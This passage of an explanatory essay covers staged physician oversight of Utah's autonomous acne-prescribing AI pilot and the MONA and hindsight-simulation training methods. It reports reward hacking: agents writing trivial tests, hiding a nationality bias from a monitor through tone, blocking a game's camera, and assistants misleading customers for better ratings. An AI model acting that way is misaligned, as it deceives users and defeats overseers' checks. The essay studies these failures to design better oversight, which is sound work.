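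Sampling then makes faults harder to find. At 50 patients a week, a 10% monthly sample contains about 22 prescriptions. If 2% of prescriptions have an error that a reviewer would recognise, a month's sample has a 36% chance of including at least one. The separate review of every side effect helps, but it would miss a patient who has no side effects, doesn't improve and stops using the app.

### The case for staging by count

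Nolla's software chooses only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. It doesn't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and patients can message a physician at any time. Most mistakes would therefore cause some irritation or a few wasted months, and the patient could then try another treatment.

Earlier trials have also shown that the standard creams work, so the main question is whether the software gives the right cream to the right patient. A physician can judge much of that straight away. This makes process oversight more suitable here than for the AI Clinician, whose doses differed from doctors' doses and had not been tested in a trial. Counting cases rather than weeks is also a sensible way to measure how often reviewers find mistakes, because the precision of that estimate depends on the number of cases reviewed.

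If physicians would change only 4% of prescriptions, ending their review can lower the share of patients who improve by at most about 4 percentage points. A trial would need around 2,400 patients in each group to detect a fall from 50% to 46%, so waiting for 12-week results would be a poor way to decide whether to keep reviewing ordinary cases. Review still matters for rare, serious mistakes, and the calculation doesn't cover mistakes the physicians would also make.

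Delay also has drawbacks. Nolla's prices start at 4.99 dollars a month, and its chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the alternative for many people is a long wait or no care. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that the state hopes to learn where AI can safely lower costs and widen access in low-risk medicine.

This case is fairly strong for acne creams, but much of it depends on the drug. Doctronic's founders told Fortune they hope to move on to new prescriptions such as antibiotics, and Utah has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more pilot proposals. A count that is adequate for a cream could be far too low for a pill that damages the liver after six months.

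### How clinical trials handle the pipeline

The state's slides list a clinical-trial framework as one long-term option for regulating medical AI. An established way to make trial decisions in stages is the group sequential design, in which investigators analyse the results at a few planned points and stop early if the evidence is already clear. The usual designs assume that each patient's result arrives soon after treatment. When results take much longer, investigators who stop recruiting are still waiting for results from patients already treated, and those results might change the conclusion.

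Lisa Hampson and Christopher Jennison worked out how to handle this in *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (2013). Their design separates the decision to stop recruiting from the decision about the treatment:

1. At each planned analysis, the investigators calculate a test statistic from the results so far. If it falls between a lower and an upper boundary, they keep recruiting.
2. If it crosses either boundary, they stop recruiting but don't yet draw a conclusion.
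3. They wait for the results of everyone already treated.
4. They recalculate the statistic with all the results and compare it with a final threshold.

The final threshold can differ from the boundaries for stopping the trial. One way to set it is to ensure that, if the treatment had no effect, a trial would be as likely to stop for apparent success and end in failure as to stop for apparent failure and end in success. These reversals then cancel out, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at the level the investigators set.

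Suppose a trial compares Nolla's software with ordinary dermatology visits. It needs about 384 patients per group, 768 in all, to have 80% power to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of patients who improve. The investigators plan to analyse the first 384 results and stop early if the answer is clear.

With 15 new patients a week, those results are in by about week 38. By then the trial has enrolled 564 people, 180 of whom are still awaiting results. Stopping at that point avoids enrolling another 204 patients, compared with 384 if results were immediate. If the dermatologists led by 12 percentage points at that stage but the 180 pending patients showed no difference, the final lead would be about 8 points.

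With 50 new patients a week, the trial enrols all 768 in just over 15 weeks. Half the results are in by week 20, too late for stopping early to reduce the number of patients enrolled. Fast enrolment shortens the trial but removes the benefit of looking early. Hampson and Jennison found the same general pattern, and showed that an early measurement that predicts the final one can recover part of the loss. For acne, this could be a spot count at week six.

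### A gate based on completed courses

Utah could apply the same principle without a full trial. The state could leave Nolla's first two stages as they are, but have a physician continue to review every case until the first 500 patients have 12-week results. In the earlier example, this would move the start of sampling from week 12 to week 24, and physicians would review 540 more cases than under the current plan. At five minutes a case and 150 dollars an hour, the extra reviews would take 45 hours and cost 6,750 dollars, or about 11 dollars for each of the 600 patients who join in those weeks. That is most of the 15 dollars each patient pays for three months, so the cost would matter to a company, but no patient would have to wait longer for a prescription.

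A stricter version would require a physician's approval in advance until the first 100 patients had finished their course. That stage would end in week 16 instead of week 4, and another 600 people would have to wait for a physician before getting their cream. This seems hard to justify for a low-risk drug, but it would be a reasonable minimum for a drug with a known risk of slow, serious harm.

The app already scans faces, so it should be able to collect results fairly cheaply by asking for another scan at week 12. But some patients won't send one. If 70 of 100 send a scan and 42 of those have improved, the share of all 100 who improved could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. The state would need to set a minimum response rate, and perhaps have someone phone a random sample of those who don't reply. It would also need a benchmark, such as the improvement rate in similar patients who saw a dermatologist,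 because many people don't improve on the first treatment even when the prescription is right.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a 24 November draft of Utah's proposed law, which defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific individual before it reaches the patient. By that definition, Nolla's patients stop getting meaningful review after the first 100, even while a physician still checks every case once the output has reached the patient. The definition makes clear who checked a prescription and when, but checking the patient's skin later could reveal faults that no review of the prescription would find.

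## Training experiments that replace late outcomes with forecasts

Utah's reviewers judge a prescription long before anyone can see whether it worked. Developers who train an AI system face this problem thousands of times, because every attempt needs a score and the true score may be months away. In January 2025, two groups proposed training on forecasts instead. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an overseer judges where each action is likely to lead. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), raters see a simulated result before they give their verdict.

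### Scoring each step on its own

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

reward now + expected sum of later rewards.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term with a judgement:

reward now + approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without seeing the action's results, and later results never change an earlier step's score.

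The method targets reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. In a made-up example, a watering controller scores points for keeping a soil probe moist and for saving water. Watering the field properly earns 1 point a week, or 20 over a 20-week season. The controller could instead earn nothing in the first week while it redirects a drip line to the probe, then earn 2 points a week by wetting only the probe. That plan earns 38 points, so ordinary training favours it. Under MONA, the controller chooses in the first week between 1 point plus the agronomist's approval for watering and 0 points plus the agronomist's approval for moving the line. Unless the agronomist thinks moving the line will help the crop, the controller waters the field.

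The agronomist only has to see no benefit in the plan's first step, and doesn't have to discover the plan itself. But a controller that could persuade the agronomist to approve that step would still be rewarded for taking it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't stop a single bad action that looks good.

### What the ordinary agents learned to exploit

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. Both methods got the same rewards, but only ordinary training let later rewards influence earlier steps.

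In the first task, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing ten tests that all used the same, already sorted list, and code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent kept writing varied tests and wrote code that sorted the list. It was not rewarded for variety, but it gained no reward from making the tests easy.

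The second task was to summarise a loan application and then accept or reject it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an applicant's cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision in 70% of cases and nationality pointed to it in all of them. With +1 for each match and −1 for each miss, the best score without using nationality is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, and then to use that tone in its later decision. A monitor that penalised any allusion to nationality almost never flagged these descriptions. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such allusions, but the agent still conveyed nationality through tone, probably because its earlier training discouraged mentioning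 it openly.

Reading an agent's log would therefore have been a poor safeguard. The researchers exposed the bias by changing only the nationality in each application, which greatly lowered the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's. An overseer could check a crop adviser similarly in an afternoon, for example by changing the brand of a fertiliser and seeing whether the recommended dose changes.

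The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes in and collect the reward twice. The ordinary agent learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't.

### What MONA cost in performance

MONA earned less training reward on all three tasks, but its programs on the coding task did better on a separate set of good tests. On the other two tasks, the reward it missed came from using nationality and from blocking the camera. The experiments therefore don't show how much useful performance MONA would lose.

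Farquhar and colleagues expect performance to drop wherever the overseer wouldn't understand the best strategy. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Team IDEAS's crowded tomatoes may be a similar case in a greenhouse. A grower who scored the spacing day by day might have given it low scores, and training on those scores would have removed the winning strategy.

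In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA, because developers could probably still notice reward hacking and fix it before it did catastrophic harm. That advice is weaker when results arrive late, because even a fairly simple controller could exploit a faulty reward for a whole season before anyone saw the problem in the harvest. MONA may therefore be worth using sooner on a farm than in a chatbot.

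### How good the overseer's forecasts have to be

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can do at least as well as an expert. The proof assumes that the approval for each action equals the true expected result if the expert took over afterwards. An agronomist may know how they would manage the rest of the season without knowing exactly what yield that would bring.

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could calculate perfect approval by solving the game. When they added random errors, the agent had to plan more steps ahead on its own to finish the task reliably. Even with large errors, they could find a planning horizon that gave good performance without cheating. This is encouraging, but an agronomist's errors are unlikely to be random. An agronomist who consistently overrates early nitrogen will train a controller that consistently applies too much of it.

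Approval also takes a lot of work. A neural-network version of the experiment used about a million steps, and a person scoring one step a minute would need more than eight working years to finish. A practical system would therefore probably need a learned overseer, a model trained to imitate a person's judgements.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this with simple classifiers. The figures in the first two rows below come from data the original team released, so they confirm the published contrast but are not an independent rerun.

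| Training method | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, about 1/650 as many as the original, and most settings had only one run. The learned overseer also had help that a real one might lack, since one of its two classifiers was trained specifically to predict cheating. This help matters because MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to know what cheating looks like.

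Heath suggests trying MONA in healthcare, where a treatment system might order a series of tests that are each defensible but together improve its measured performance in ways that harm the patient. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

### Why false advice gets good ratings

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. RLHF is already close to MONA, because a person scores one answer at a time by how good it seems. Liang and colleagues show that RLHF can go badly wrong when the rater knows less than the model.

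Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. A good purchase is worth 1 to the customer, a useless one −1, and leaving empty-handed 0. An honest assistant says that none will do, and the customer leaves with 0. A dishonest one convinces the customer that there is a 95% chance that the cheapest set has 8K. The customer then expects

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9

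and rates the conversation highly, although the purchase is really worth −1. The rating depends on a forecast, and the answer being rated has changed the forecast. If the customer first learns what the television can do, the lie loses its advantage.

*Position* (2026) also argues that single-session ratings favour answers that feel supportive in the moment, even when they lead to worse long-term outcomes. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that one-off judgements can mislead when the consequences come later, and calls for methods that account for when people make their judgements. Asking the same users again after a month would give real hindsight but bring back the delay that simulation is meant to avoid.

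### The shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues trained small language models from Meta's Llama family as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer had to ask for this information. A larger Llama model played the customer, chose a product and compared pairs of conversations. In ordinary training, the larger model compared the conversations right after choosing, while in hindsight training it was first told whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

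The researchers measured satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. They scored real benefit as −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. With ordinary training, one model's satisfaction score reached 0.97 while its real benefit fell to −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and real benefit was 0.18. The results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

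They then tested another pair of models on 200 people, half of whom used each model.

| Average per participant | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after choosing (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two assistants apart until they learned the result, which is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in quality. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with answers written in advance, so the number of participants makes it look larger than it was, and its p-values may be too low.

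A separate study compared the simulated customer's preferences with those of real customers. The simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten scenarios tested, but one that agreed only 74% of the time would still have a 5% chance of matching all ten.

Hindsight training also failed in some cases. One assistant told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The customer would find that the racks were adjustable and be satisfied, despite having overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues attribute such failures to the customer seeing nothing about the other products. Patients and farmers usually lack the same kind of information, since they see the result of only one treatment.

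### Whether a model can exploit the simulator

A model trained on simulated results might learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that these mistakes don't depend on what the assistant says, provided the simulator isn't given the conversation. For example, describing a television differently doesn't improve its simulated resolution, so the assistant has no incentive to mislead. When they replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own small model, the real benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

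This answer covers lies but not wrong advice. Even if the simulator's errors don't depend on the assistant's wording, they may depend on which action it recommends. In the made-up wheat field, the crop model omits mildew, so its forecasts favour too much nitrogen. Raters who saw those forecasts would prefer the adviser that recommended the higher dose. That adviser would describe the simulated harvest truthfully, but the farmer would still lose money. The small simulator's good result is only mildly reassuring, because that simulator had to predict whether a product had a particular feature, which is far easier than predicting a yield.

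The simulated customer may be another weakness, because its choices have to depend on the conversation. Farquhar and colleagues found a related problem in the loan task, where they scored each summary by whether a separate, fixed model made the rewarded decision after reading it. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality came back even though the agent was still optimising one step at a time.

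### Choosing between foresight and simulated results

Farquhar and colleagues cite the loan result as evidence against hindsight simulation. They would rather keep foresight and address flattery and other single-step problems in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools. They rank six ways of producing approval, from the overseer's own predictions, through simulated outcomes, to the real outcome, and expect safety to fall as approval depends more on outcomes. Even a prediction market could be risky, because traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward and push up the approval.

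Much of the disagreement arises because the two experiments had different faults. In the loan task, the outcome measure rewarded discrimination, and simulating the outcome reproduced that fault. In the shopping task, the outcome measure was sound but the rater's forecast was faulty. Simulated results therefore make more sense when overseers trust the measure and the simulator more than their own foresight, and foresight is the better choice when they can recognise a sensible step but don't trust the final score.

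Slow processes can have both problems. Survival at 90 days is a sound measure for a sepsis patient, but doctors disagree about doses and no simulator predicts survival reliably. Simulators are better for greenhouse crops, but profit did not account for the plants' health or appearance. One option is to train on simulated results and let an experienced grower veto individual steps. The grower would catch extreme doses but would also block some unusual strategies that work.

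Another option is to give the rater more information. This would have solved the television problem without a simulator, because a rater who could see the product table would have caught the false claim. An agronomist with a soil test and the field's history can also catch false statements about the present, but still can't know what the yield will be.

### From five minutes to a season

Both experiments shortened the delay. The coding and loan tasks had two steps each, and the grid game had at most 50. Half the participants in the shopping study finished within five minutes, which included giving the rating used to represent long-term satisfaction. The facts they learned at the end had been true all along, whereas a wheat yield doesn't exist yet in April.

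MONA's argument about incentives doesn't depend on the length of the delay. If a harvest score never affects training on the earlier steps, training gives the controller no reason to set up a plan in April whose only reward is that score. The overseer also scores each step separately, so nobody has to work out which of 20 waterings caused a poor yield. Training can run as fast as the overseer can judge, so the latency in Christiano's low-stakes argument stays short. The case against immediate ratings should also carry over, and may be stronger for crops and patients, because a farmer rating a fertiliser plan in April has even less information about the result than someone choosing a television.

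Whether the forecasts would be good enough is untested. Liang and colleagues say that complex processes with several stages may need a more adaptive kind of simulation, and a growing season is such a process. The simulation also has to run long enough. Their theory shows that, with a discount factor of γ per step, a rater who sees the first n steps can still be wrong by up to γⁿ of the largest possible difference between two policies. With weekly steps and a γ of 0.99, the error after 20 weeks of simulated results could be as much as 82% of that difference. This bound is too pessimistic for a crop that ends at harvest, but it is a real concern for a fish stock or a chronic illness.

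Replaying real events removes the need for a simulator. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents over weeks of recorded events. In one of its methods, after each simulated day, the agent receives a summary of its past commitments and their outcomes. The outcomes are real, and they arrive as fast as the replay runs. Replay suits an agent that makes forecasts or raises alarms, since its choices needn't change what happened, but it suits a fertiliser controller much less, because the record contains only the yield that followed the farmer's own doses.

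Researchers could still use old records to test the overseers. Growers could score the logged decisions from past greenhouse crops without knowing the results, and researchers could then compare the scores with the profits. The six crops of 2024 would be too few, and many growers already know who won, but commercial greenhouses have records of many more crops. If the scores predicted profit no better than a simple rule of thumb, a controller trained on them would learn little from the growers' foresight.
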